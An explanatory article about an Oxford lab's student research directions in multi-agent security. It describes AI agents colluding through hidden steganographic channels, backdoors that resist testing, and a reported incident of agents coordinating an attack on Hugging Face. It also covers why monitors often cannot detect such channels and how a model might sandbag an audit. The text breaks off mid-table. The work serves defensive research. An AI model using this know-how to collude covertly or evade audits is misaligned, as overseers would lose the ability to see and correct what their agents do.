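# The Oxford Witt Lab's student research directions in multi-agent security

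## The lab, its list for students and the field it named

The Oxford Witt Lab (OWL) is a research group in the University of Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. It works on the safety and security of artificial intelligence, particularly what can go wrong when several AI agents interact. An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, such as by browsing websites, running code, sending messages or making bookings. Christian Schroeder de Witt, a machine-learning researcher with degrees in physics and computer science, founded the lab and runs it. The lab publishes a list of four example research directions for students who want to work with it: strategic cyber agents, undetectable threats, foundations of interpretability, and multi-agent evaluation science.

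### The lab and where it sits

The lab's mission is to make the large-scale use of advanced AI less risky through "technical assurance", according to Christian Schroeder de Witt's University of Oxford staff profile as of June 2026. The lab uses this term to mean disciplined, auditable evidence that an AI system will stay within stated safety and security bounds. The evidence must cover the system's design, its behaviour under test and its behaviour in use, and must hold up when an adversary attacks the system or other agents are present. A good benchmark score falls well short of this because it covers only behaviour under test, and usually only one agent at a time.

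Fellowships pay for much of the work. Schroeder de Witt holds a Research Fellowship from the Royal Academy of Engineering and an AI2050 Early Career Fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. According to the June profile, he is about to take up an Open Fellowship from EPSRC, the British research council for engineering and the physical sciences. The profile puts the funding he has won as sole principal investigator at more than £3.5 million. Schmidt Sciences' page about him, *Christian Schroeder de Witt*, gives a figure of over $4 million and lists the Foresight Institute and Open Philanthropy among the donors. The two figures probably cover much the same grants in different currencies. The AI2050 project starts from the premise that some attacks by or between AI agents may be impossible to detect even in theory, and it looks for designs that would stay safe anyway.

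Public pages up to August 2026 place the lab at Oxford, but later sources differ on whether it is there or at University College London. In April, *Christian Schroeder de Witt*, an entry on the University of Oxford's Intelligent Earth site, listed him as a supervisor there and as head of the "Oxford Witt Lab for Trust in AI". In June, Oxford's engineering department listed him as an associate member of its faculty, and in August Schmidt Sciences still listed him as a research fellow at Oxford. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) gives his address as "Witt Lab, University College London", but its title page also places a co-author, Brandon Kaplowitz, at "Witt Lab, University of Oxford". This version of the paper cites an investigation from late August, so it cannot be older than that. On 30 September, the Oxford engineering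 department's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* referred to "Oxford Engineering's Witt Lab", while apparently giving Schroeder de Witt a visiting title.

Most likely, his main post has moved, or is moving, to London, and the group now spans the two universities. It is unclear whether he can still formally supervise an Oxford degree project, so an applicant would do well to ask before planning a year around one. Oxford students were working in the group in September. Aaron Rose, a third-year engineering undergraduate, is first author of the collusion paper and leads that line of work with Carissa Cullen, who is doing a DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD).

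### What the list offers

The Department of Computer Science hosts a copy of the list, the University of Oxford's *Oxford Witt Lab Projects*, and the details below follow that copy as it stood in March 2026. No newer copy has turned up, but the engineering profile links to a page of directions on the lab's own site, which the lab could change without anyone updating the department's copy. The reading lists include a preprint from December 2025, so the text dates from that winter or later.

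The department marks the projects as suitable for students on the MSc in Advanced Computer Science and for third- and fourth-year undergraduates in computer science (Parts B and C of the degree). A project is optional in the third year and compulsory in the fourth, according to the University of Oxford's *Student Projects*. The lab's own invitation is open more broadly to senior undergraduates, master's students and doctoral students, and the engineering profile also includes visiting students. The lab promises "regular, close supervision" and wants projects that can lead to a publication. Students may also propose a project if it fits the lab's themes or "pushes in an exciting new direction". They apply by emailing a CV and a short account of their background and interests. The lab warns that it gets too many emails to answer them all.

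As evidence that this works, the lab points to a prize for the best MSc thesis (the Tony Hoare Prize), several papers at leading AI conferences, and a best-paper award at a workshop. It gives no names or titles for any of these. Other sources support the claim about papers. Besides Rose, one example is Linas Nasvytis, the first author of a paper on the reading lists. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers, lists Nasvytis in *Cooperative AI* as an MSc student in statistics supervised by Schroeder de Witt. The lab is the only source for the two prizes.

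Two of the lab's older notices on the computer science site each describe a single, narrow project. *Multi-Agent Illusory Attacks and Defenses* builds on the group's research into illusory attacks, which manipulate what an agent observes while remaining statistically hard to detect. The student would study how a team of agents might mount such an attack together and how defenders might work together to detect it. The notice lists poker and autonomous driving as possible test cases and names a software library to work in. *Preventing Malicious Collusion between Advanced AI Systems* concerns whether pressure to perform well could lead a team of AI agents with a scheduling or negotiating job to hide part of what they tell each other from the human principals who can read their messages. The student would survey the known ways of hiding information, work out what an AI model would need to know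 and be able to do to use them, and then test current models.

Neither notice has a date, but their references suggest that both were written in the winter of 2023–24. The first cites one paper as under review for a 2024 conference and another as accepted for a different conference that year. The second cites the group's own paper on collusion, which came out in 2024, as "to appear". The later list includes both topics, under undetectable threats, but without the instructions. The old notices told students roughly what the first month would involve, while the new directions leave them to choose the question and work out most of the scope, with help from a supervisor in the first few conversations.

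### The four directions and their reading

Under "strategic cyber agents", the lab wants to build AI agents that attack or defend computer networks over long periods. These agents would plan using a "world model", an internal prediction of how the network will respond to their actions. Students can also test such agents in realistic settings or work on formal methods, which aim to prove mathematically that a system has a given property.

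The lab uses the term "undetectable threats" for attacks and hidden channels that an observer cannot distinguish from normal behaviour, whether in practice or in principle. Examples are steganography, which hides the fact that a message is being sent, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when it receives a secret trigger. The direction also covers defensive tools for noticing hidden coordination or unfamiliar dynamics.

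Foundations of interpretability is about how far people can understand a model by examining its internal workings. Understanding may be limited because human effort is scarce and because more than one causal explanation may fit the same measurements. Students can try to establish such limits through theory or experiment, or look for methods that get around them.

Multi-agent evaluation science is the study of how to measure capability, robustness and security in groups of interacting agents. The lab particularly emphasises sim-to-real transfer, meaning how far behaviour measured in simulation holds in the open world.

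Each of the four directions has a reading list. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) is on three of them and sets out the field to which the lab assigns most of this work. Some works appear on more than one list, so the 17 entries cover 13 distinct works. In the table, NeurIPS and ICLR are the large annual machine-learning conferences, COLM is a newer conference on language models, and AAMAS is the main conference on autonomous agents.

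| Work | First author | Where and when | Direction | Schroeder de Witt an author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* | Schroeder de Witt | Preprint, 2025 | Cyber; threats; evaluation | Yes |
| *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* | Motwani | NeurIPS 2024 | Cyber | Yes |
| *MALT* | Motwani | COLM 2025 | Cyber | Yes |
| *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* | Davies | NeurIPS 2025 | Cyber; threats | Yes |
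| *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* | Debenedetti | Preprint, 2025 | Cyber | No |
| *REAL* | Garg | Preprint, 2025 | Cyber | Yes |
| *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* | Schroeder de Witt, jointly with Sokota | ICLR 2023 | Threats | Yes |
| *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* | Draguns | NeurIPS 2024 | Threats; interpretability | Yes |
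| *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* | Nasvytis | AAMAS 2024 | Threats | Yes |
| *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* | Schroeder de Witt, jointly with Foerster | NeurIPS 2019 | Threats | Yes |
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Méloux | Preprint, 2025 | Interpretability | No |
| *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* | Mudide | ICLR 2025 (the lab's list has 2024) | Interpretability | Yes |
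| *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* | Hammond | Report, 2025 | Evaluation | Yes |

Schroeder de Witt is an author of eleven of the thirteen entries, so the lists introduce students to the group's own work more than to the wider literature. The lists are also uneven, as the evaluation direction has only two entries, both broad overviews with no experiments. The only benchmark for AI agents, *REAL*, is listed under cyber agents.

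### Multi-agent security

The name "multi-agent security" goes back to a 2023 NeurIPS workshop. Schroeder de Witt defined the term two years later, which required him to define a multi-agent system first. He qualifies most of the six clauses in his definition of a multi-agent system with "may" or "typically". For instance, agents may keep private information, and they typically pursue their own goals or those of whoever sent them. The definition requires only that two or more autonomous AI agents make their own decisions and interact, either by sending messages or by changing a shared environment. It covers both a team of agents that one company builds for one job and an open marketplace where strangers' agents bargain with each other.

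Multi-agent security is the study of threats that arise or grow through such interaction, and of defences against them. The full definition also covers the design of safer protocols and environments, the places where groups of agents meet human users and institutions, and the trade-off between security and performance. That trade-off comes from how modern agents communicate. Older distributed systems exchange messages in rigid formats, which an engineer can check against a specification. Agents built on language models write to each other more or less freely, and Schroeder de Witt considers this freedom essential for handling tasks that nobody foresaw. But free text also allows secret collusion, in which agents coordinate against their overseers' wishes without this showing in what they write. Forcing the agents back into fixed formats would remove much of the opportunity for collusion, but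 also much of the agents' usefulness. Schroeder de Witt writes that it is still unknown how much performance must be given up for a given gain in security.

Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that computer scientists have worried about untrustworthy participants in networks for decades, but he argues for a new field because the existing ones each cover only part of the problem. Cryptographers know how to let parties who distrust each other compute something together, though he notes that some of their methods do not yet scale to the largest AI models. Game theorists can work out how a defender should commit scarce guards against a clever attacker, and security staff at Los Angeles airport have used such a model. But game theory is less useful for behaviour far from equilibrium, and real agents may often behave that way. Research on AI security has mostly concerned attacks on one model at a time.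 This is a fair case for joining these fields up, though it leaves open how much of the eventual answer will come from applying existing tools carefully.

The field has a subject of its own because of the claim that security is non-compositional, meaning that agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system. For example, an office might run two agents. One can read the staff's private calendars but cannot send anything outside the building. The other writes to customers but cannot open the calendars. Neither can leak an appointment on its own. But if they share a notes file, the first might summarise the week there, as asked, and the second might use that summary to add a friendly detail to a letter, mentioning that the director is in hospital on Thursday. Both would have done their jobs without breaking any rule that applied to them. Testing either agent alone would miss the leak,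 because it depends on both.

Testing the combinations instead quickly becomes more work as agents are added. A set of *n* agents has 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 possible groups of two or more, so three agents can form 4 groups and ten can form 1,013.

Since July 2026 the field has had a large real-world example. The University of Oxford's engineers, citing an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, report that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working alone began exchanging messages without permission. Around 700 of them then jointly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for several days. The case supports the part of the definition about shared environments because, as Rose and colleagues describe, the agents had no channel for communicating until they made one using a software flaw. It is weaker evidence for non-compositional security because it does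 not establish that any one of these agents would have behaved well by itself.

*Open Challenges* has changed a good deal since the lab put it on the reading lists. In May 2025 it had a single author, who called it "preliminary work". That version offers a taxonomy of threats and a catalogue of open problems, along with a survey of AI in cyber attack and defence and some speculation about networks of agents that might become intelligent as a whole. The version of April 2026 has 24 authors, adds a framework for governance, and sorts the open problems into six areas:

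- environment design, or how to set up the spaces in which agents meet;
- provenance, the record of where an agent or a message comes from;
- protocols, the rules by which agents communicate;
- monitoring;
- containment, which means keeping a failure from spreading;
- attribution, or tracing harm back to whoever is responsible for it.

Other people have started to use the name. In June 2026 OWASP, a non-profit organisation whose security guidance many software companies follow, set up a research council on AI agents with multi-agent security as its first topic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). The council's spokesman, John Sotiropoulos, is one of the 24 authors, so this is not quite independent uptake. A better sign is that the field now has competing overviews. *SoK* (2026), a survey from September whose full title begins "When Safe Agents Fail Together",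 cites more than a dozen earlier overviews of agent and multi-agent security. It organises the subject around what happens when a task crosses from one principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for) to another, whereas earlier overviews organised it by component, type of attack or governance concern.

The student list is older than the six areas and only partly matches them. It doesn't mention provenance, containment or attribution, which leaves obvious room for a student to propose work on them. Monitoring comes up repeatedly, and the group's own results are least encouraging there, since several of them concern threats that a monitor cannot detect.

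## Undetectable threats: what detection can and cannot do

*Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues, 2018), the oldest paper on the lab's reading lists, looks at how teams of agents can act together without sending each other messages. It involves no attacker. The agents use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward. A single controller can coordinate a team well, but it needs a constant link to every member, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. Agents that decide separately need no link, but they often have to ignore useful observations because acting on those observations would make the agents unpredictable to their teammates.

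The paper's solution is to use common knowledge, which consists of facts that every member of a group knows, that every member knows the others know, and so on without end. Suppose two robots face each other and each knows how far the other can see. Each can work out part of what the other observes, so their positions are common knowledge between them. A third robot that watches both from outside their view shares no common knowledge with either.

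Each agent computes the common knowledge from its own observations and feeds it into a policy that the whole group learned in training. Because every agent has the same input, they all get the same joint plan, and each carries out its own part. If the policy chooses at random, the agents use a random seed agreed beforehand so that they all make the same choice. A top-level controller splits the team into pairs. A controller for each pair then either picks a joint action or, when private observations are more useful, lets each agent decide alone.

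In a simple two-player game, this method did as well as separate learners when the players had no common knowledge, and as well as a central controller when everything they observed was common knowledge. In three battle scenarios from the video game StarCraft II, it needed less training than QMIX, the best earlier method, and ended with a similar win rate. The number of possible pairings is a bottleneck, since eleven agents can pair off in 10,395 ways (with one left over), but training with a random subset of the pairings reduced performance only slightly.

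The lab doesn't say why it lists this work under undetectable threats, but the reason is probably that a monitor looking for messages between the agents would find none, however closely they coordinated. The monitor could study their actions instead, but two agents that respond sensibly to the same scene will often act alike, so similar behaviour is weak evidence of a plan. The agents in the paper had the advantage of training together, which agents belonging to strangers would lack. But copies of one language model also share their parameters, so the set-up may be less artificial now than it was in 2018, though the paper did not test language models.

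### What perfect security means

When agents do exchange messages, they may hide one message inside another. In the classic 1984 version of the problem, two prisoners plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. The warden wins by noticing that the letters hide something, even without working out what.

Let P₀ be the probability distribution of ordinary content and P₁ the distribution of content that carries a hidden message. Cachin's 1998 model measures the difference between them by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A scheme is perfectly secure when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are identical. This is a much stricter requirement than looking innocent to a reader, because every statistical pattern has to match exactly. When the distributions do match, "no statistical test can reliably detect" the hidden message, as Wang and Moulin write in *Perfectly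 Secure Steganography*.

*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) showed that the best rate a perfectly secure scheme can achieve is tied to minimum entropy coupling, an optimisation problem in information theory. The experiments used GPT-2 and models that generate sound and images, so people can build schemes that meet the definition.

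The guarantee covers only the content. In Oxford Sparks' *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications*, the researchers warn that someone could still find a steganography app on a user's phone. The sender and receiver must also share a private key beforehand, according to *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024). Sharing the key gives a watcher an earlier chance to catch them.

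### The most a detector can achieve

Any detector amounts to a rule that raises an alarm on some set of messages. The total variation distance between P₀ and P₁ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one set. It follows that:

hit rate ≤ false-alarm rate + total variation distance

The hit rate is the share of hidden messages that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary messages that do. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) uses an equivalent bound for a watcher trying to tell whether a noisy channel is in use. At a distance of 0.05, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 6% of hidden messages. At a distance of zero, it catches exactly 1%, the same as if it raised alarms at random.

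The alarms would also be hard to use. If 100 of 10,000 messages hid something, the detector with the 6% ceiling would raise about 99 false alarms and at most 6 true ones. These limits hold even for a detector that knows both distributions exactly and has unlimited computing power, and a real detector will usually do worse.

More observations can help, but Pinsker's inequality limits how much. It states that the total variation distance is at most √(D/2), where D is the divergence in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). If one message has a divergence of 0.005 nats, the distance is at most 0.05. Divergence adds up over independent messages, so 100 such messages have a total divergence of 0.5 nats and a distance of at most 0.5. The table applies this to a detector that judges a whole batch of messages at once, with a 1% false alarm rate.

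| Independent messages | Total divergence (nats) | Largest possible distance | Ceiling on hit rate | Hit rate if the divergence is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 6% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 17% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 51% | 1% |
| 400 | 2 | 1 | No limit from this bound | 1% |

A detector may not reach these ceilings. But if every message differs from ordinary content by the same small amount, and the defender knows both distributions, then in theory the chance of missing the hidden channel at a fixed false-alarm rate shrinks exponentially as messages accumulate. Collecting enough messages can therefore expose a nearly perfect scheme, but it doesn't help against a perfect one, whose messages have the same distribution as ordinary content.

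### Noticing unfamiliar dynamics

Most accidents and many attacks will differ clearly from normal behaviour, so out-of-distribution detection, which compares what an agent meets in use with what it met in training, can still help. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that earlier tests of such detectors were too easy. Those tests added fresh random noise at every step or made a lasting change, such as stronger gravity. A smudge on a robot's camera instead produces errors that resemble each other from one moment to the next.

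The paper distinguishes sensory anomalies, which change what the agent observes, from semantic anomalies, which change how the environment itself behaves. Its new tests cover both, and one simpler test gives the agent only a stream of noise. The agent first trains with uncorrelated noise. At a random moment in each test, the noise becomes correlated with its own value one or two steps earlier. Its strength stays the same, so a detector that examines one step at a time has little to detect.

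The detector DEXTER analyses the last ten steps together. For each quantity that the agent observes, it computes many statistics, such as the number of peaks, the median and the correlation between successive values. It passes these to an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that repeatedly split the data. Unusual cases tend to end up alone after only a few splits, which gives them a high anomaly score. DEXTER then averages the scores across the observed quantities.

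An extension, DEXTER+C, adds up evidence over time. At each step, it adds the new anomaly score to a running total, subtracts the average score from normal operation, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, set so that about 1% of normal episodes would trigger an alarm. Many small deviations can therefore cause an alarm even if none would alone.

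The main competing method, PEDM, predicts the next state of the environment and measures the prediction error. The table gives the range of AUROC scores for both methods, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. Cartpole (balancing a pole), Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) and Reacher (moving a robot arm to a target) are standard simulated tasks.

| Test | PEDM | DEXTER |
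|---|---|---|
| Noise stream alone | 0.50–0.51 | 0.83–0.89 |
| Correlated noise in observations, Cartpole | 0.51–0.62 | 0.81–0.93 |
| Correlated noise in observations, Acrobot | 0.50–0.57 | 0.71–0.99 |
| Correlated noise in observations, Reacher | 0.50–0.87 | 0.60–0.97 |
| Correlated noise in the environment, Cartpole | 0.56–0.66 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Correlated noise in the environment, Reacher | 0.50–0.55 | 0.51–0.70 |
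| Older benchmarks, minor anomalies | 0.59–0.82 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Older benchmarks, severe anomalies | 0.56–1.00 | 0.55–0.73 |

DEXTER is clearly better than PEDM at the problem it was designed for, though on Reacher it is sometimes barely better than guessing. In the noise-stream test, DEXTER+C raised the alarm after 20 to 28 steps on average, while PEDM with the same accumulating rule reached the 200-step limit. PEDM is usually far better at detecting severe, sudden changes. When a large constant offset was added to the agent's actions in Cartpole, PEDM needed about one step to detect it and DEXTER+C about 53. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors.

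The DEXTER paper also acknowledges that its tests used only simulation, with a fixed window and no noise correlated across several observed quantities. For security, a more serious gap is that no attacker in these tests adapted to the detector. The paper mentions illusory attacks as a reason to watch for patterns over time, but does not test DEXTER against one. Work on the general problem has continued in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) and *DEEDEE* (2025), which both cite the paper.

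### The steganographic gap

All these methods need a record of what normal looks like. Such a record is hard to get for the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers, because a defender would first have to know which examples hide something, and the style of normal reasoning differs from model to model. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, including Schroeder de Witt, therefore propose measuring what a text allows its readers to do (*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, 2026).

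The steganographic gap compares a Receiver, which may know the hidden code, with a Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know it. An auditor gives both the same task, with and without the suspect text, and records how much the text improves each one's score. The gap is the Receiver's improvement minus the Sentinel's. If the text raises the Receiver's accuracy from 40% to 70% and the Sentinel's from 40% to 50%, the gap is 20 percentage points. Dividing by the Receiver's improvement of 30 points gives a normalised gap of 0.67, meaning that the Sentinel does not get two-thirds of the benefit the Receiver gets from the text.

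The classical definition follows if the task is to say whether a message hides something and half of the messages do. Without seeing the message, both readers are right half the time. The Receiver, which knows the code, is always right once it sees the message, so it gains ½. The best possible Sentinel is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance, so it gains TV/2. The normalised gap is then 1 − TV, which is exactly 1 under perfect security. At the distance of 0.05 used earlier, the Sentinel would be right 52.5% of the time and the gap would be 0.95.

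Current models are not good at hidden reasoning, so the researchers had to create it to test the measure. In one experiment, they trained models to track a series of coin flips using codewords for heads and tails. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the Sentinel had learned none of the codewords, and close to zero when it was the same model as the Receiver. Giving the Sentinel more time to reason also narrowed the gap, because it worked out the code more often. In another experiment, a model signalled loan decisions through the tone of its summaries. The gap was not positive, because any capable model could read the tone.

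Anwar and colleagues also criticise a test that Anthropic has used to look for encoded reasoning. The test paraphrases a model's reasoning and checks whether a new model learns less from the paraphrase than from the original. They planted six known signals in loan summaries, and a mild paraphraser fully removed only one. A more aggressive paraphraser did better but damaged the meaning in 12–24% of the summaries, depending on the signal, so a drop in performance could come from lost facts. The steganographic gap was positive for all six signals. However, one of the larger gaps arose partly because the Sentinel was unfamiliar with the style of the summaries, and its accuracy rose from 48% to 65% when it rewrote them first.

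Anwar and colleagues treat this as part of a general limit, which is that an auditor cannot tell from a positive gap whether the sender hid something or the Sentinel was just a weaker reader. A Receiver could also underperform on purpose to shrink the gap, or act on the information only after the audit has ended. They also prove that for any finite set of auditing tasks, some hidden message will show no gap on any of them and still be useful for another task. A message can also become useful only in combination with a fact that the auditor left out.

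The method also requires the auditor to intercept the text and replay it to the Receiver in a safe setting. A developer can do this with its own model's reasoning, which is what the experiments cover. The paper treats the extension to messages between agents as trivial. The definition does extend easily, but the necessary access is much harder to get, because an auditor in an open marketplace would rarely be able to run a stranger's agent, let alone run it with its private key.

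### Possible attacks and deployed agents

Showing that an attack is possible in theory may reveal little about what agents do in practice. Evidence from current models supports this objection. In research that Anwar and colleagues review, models can use simple codes when told to, but get worse at it as the text grows longer or more complex. OpenAI's o3 has produced oddly worded reasoning, and nobody has established whether the wording encodes anything. Investigators could trace the channel that agents used in the July attack on Hugging Face afterwards, so it was not undetectable.

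The lab's other papers on the subject mostly identify further possible threats. Motwani and colleagues, in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, study how agents might hide communication from their overseers and how well current models can do so. *Illusory Attacks* covers the manipulated observations described earlier. Draguns and colleagues, in *Unelicitable Backdoors*, argue that a model could contain a backdoor that testers cannot trigger. Davies and colleagues, in the *Pointwise Defences* paper, find that safeguards for customised models have fundamental limits when they check each request or response separately. None of the four papers establishes how often these problems occur outside the laboratory.

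The objection is right about frequency, but the theory concerns how much a defender can conclude when no alarm sounds. Suppose a defender thinks there is a 10% chance that a message hides something, and the best available detector has the 1% false-alarm rate and 6% hit rate from earlier. If no alarm sounds, the probability falls only to about 9.5%. At a distance of zero, it stays at 10%. A company's clean monitoring record therefore shows very little about threats of this kind, however rare they may be.

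The lab responds by designing systems to stay secure without relying on anomaly detection. The University of Oxford's profile of Schroeder de Witt gives the limits of detectability as the reason for "security-by-design", which it pairs with anomaly detection for weak signals. In the earlier office example, the designer would keep the two agents from sharing any file, which would prevent the leak whether or not a monitor would have detected it.

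This is a good answer where a designer can block the dangerous step without losing the useful one. It is harder to apply to agents that coordinate through common knowledge, because there is no message channel to close and the agents need to see their surroundings to do their jobs. A designer would have to limit the damage any joint action could cause, for example by requiring a person to approve irreversible steps. The lab has published more on the limits of detection than on designs that avoid them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the only work on its reading lists with "by design" in the title, is by other researchers.

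Detection may be more effective when the defender can see more than the agents' outputs. The bounds above apply to whatever the detector observes, and two models that produce identical text may still differ in their internal activity.

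## Interpretability: from sparse autoencoders to detecting collusion

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, with each layer computing its list from the previous layer's. Anyone who runs the model can record these activations, and interpretability researchers use them to explain how the model arrives at its outputs. A defender might also use them to detect coordination that isn't visible in the agents' messages. The lab's research direction starts from the reasons this might not work.

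### What limits an explanation

The University of Oxford's copy of the list names four obstacles, one of which is human effort. If a tool splits a model's activity into 32,768 features and a person spends a minute labelling each, the work takes about 546 hours. A language model can write the labels instead, but a person still has to check them.

Another is identifiability, meaning whether the data are enough to distinguish between rival explanations. If two parts of a network are always active together in the test data, observation alone can't show which one causes the output. Switching one off may settle this simple case, but it may not settle a larger one in which several different circuits can each account for the same behaviour.

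Interpretability also faces information-theoretic barriers. A function that turns 20 yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer can be written as a table with 1,048,576 entries, and most such tables have no description much shorter than a million bits. A trained network is far more orderly than a random table, so a short explanation may well exist, but nothing guarantees one. Somebody may also have scrambled part of the network on purpose, as with the backdoors that resist inspection.

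### Switch Sparse Autoencoders

Single neurons are hard to interpret because a network often uses the same neuron for several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the first network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Its encoder gives every feature a score. In the common "TopK" version, it keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder adds up the directions for those *k* features, each multiplied by its score, to rebuild the original activations. Training reduces the squared error between the original and rebuilt activations. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what it stands for.

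The encoder does most of the computation because it has to score the whole dictionary to find the *k* directions the decoder uses. With 32,768 features, scoring each list of 768 activations takes 768 × 32,768, or about 25.2 million, multiplications.

Mudide, Engels and colleagues, including Schroeder de Witt, reduced this computation in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They split the dictionary into smaller autoencoders called experts and added a router that sends each list of activations to a single expert. With 32 experts, each has 1,024 features. The router needs 768 × 32 multiplications and the chosen expert's encoder needs 768 × 1,024, for a total of about 0.81 million, roughly 31 times fewer than the undivided dictionary's encoder needs. Memory use doesn't fall, because the computer still has to store every expert.

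The router is trained together with the experts. The chosen expert's output is multiplied by the router's confidence in that choice, so training to reduce errors in the copy also adjusts the router. A further penalty discourages the router from sending nearly everything to a few experts.

The tests used GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. For the same training compute, the switch design rebuilt the activations more accurately with a given number of active features, but the ordinary TopK design did better with the same total number of features. Experts can't share features, so when two of them use the same one, each has to learn its own copy, which wastes space in the dictionary. The switch design's features seemed about as easy to interpret as those from other designs.

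This saved a useful amount of computation, though on a model that is tiny by current standards. The amount of computation isn't among the four obstacles, and the method may worsen the shortage of human effort by producing more features to label. An accurate copy also doesn't show that the network itself uses those features.

### The dead salmon test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025), a paper from outside the lab, is named after a brain-imaging experiment. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that appeared to respond. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and testing each one separately will produce some positives by chance. With 8,000 volumes and a threshold of one in a thousand, about eight should pass even if none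 of them responds.

Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem. They point out that several popular methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. These methods include feature attribution (scoring how much each input contributed to an output), sparse autoencoders, probes (simple classifiers trained on activations), and some causal analyses.

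The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher would state which explanations are possible, use the interpretability method to choose among them, report how uncertain the choice is, and test the chosen explanation against a specific alternative. Suppose a probe recognises some property with an AUROC of 0.80. If probes on random networks average 0.78, the result is almost no evidence of what the model learned. It would be much more interesting if those probes averaged 0.60 and rarely exceeded 0.65.

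This is good advice, but beating a random network rules out only one kind of mistake, and the right comparison depends on the claim. A claim to have detected collusion would be better tested against an agent that knows about the plot but refuses to join it.

### Probes on a group of agents

The lab's own test of interpretability as a defence is its collusion paper. Aaron Rose, an undergraduate, led the project and is joint first author with Carissa Cullen, a DPhil student. Rose says in a University of Oxford article that the group built its own benchmark because it lacked suitable data and computing power. Poker and the film *21* gave him the idea for the benchmark's card game.

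The detection framework, HELIOS, records each agent's activations at the end of its public messages. A linear probe, trained on examples of colluding and honest agents, finds the direction in activation space that best separates the two. An agent's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. HELIOS then combines the scores or activations of the whole group into one number and raises an alarm if that number passes a threshold.

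Combining them is difficult because the colluding agents, if there are any, are unknown. Four agents have 11 possible subgroups of two or more, and eight have 247. If the subgroup and the exact effect of collusion on the scores were known, the best test, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, would compare how likely the observed scores are under collusion and under honesty. Without that information, the monitor can use whichever subgroup fits the scores best (a generalised likelihood-ratio test) or average over all the subgroups.

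Neither approach is always best. A rule that looks for one extreme score suits a group in which one agent stands out, while a rule that adds up evidence suits several agents with slightly raised scores. The same is true over time, since a rare but strong signal favours taking the maximum and a constant weak one favours taking the sum. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is the most powerful in every case, and they think that none is likely to exist. They therefore compare five methods:

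- Peak Suspicion takes the highest score in the group.
- Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.
- Asymmetry Probe is a classifier that uses the variance, range and mean of the scores, along with the Deception Split.
- Sorted Concatenation puts the agents' full activations in order of score, compresses them and trains a classifier on the result.
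- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are, averaged over every pair.

If one group scores 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and −0.4 and another scores 2.1, 0.1, 0.0 and −0.2, Peak Suspicion gives both groups 2.1. Deception Split gives the first 2.0 and the second only 1.2, because the second has a single outlier. Both methods are generalised likelihood-ratio tests if the scores are independent and normally distributed. According to the paper, though, the scores generally won't be independent, which is to be expected when agents read each other's messages.

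### How well the detectors worked

The group's benchmark, NARCBench, has three parts. Core consists of 50 committee decisions in 17 fields, each run once with four honest agents and once with two colluders among the four. Transfer has six other kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations and news writing, with 72 runs in all. Stego has 20 card games, again with and without colluders. When there are colluders, one player passes information to another through ordinary table talk, using a code they agreed on beforehand. The researchers trained the probes on Core alone and applied them unchanged to the other two parts. At least one method reached an AUROC of 1.00 on Core for every model.

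| Part and model | Sorted Concatenation | Activation Alignment | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split | Asymmetry Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stego, Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stego, Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stego, DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Stego, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
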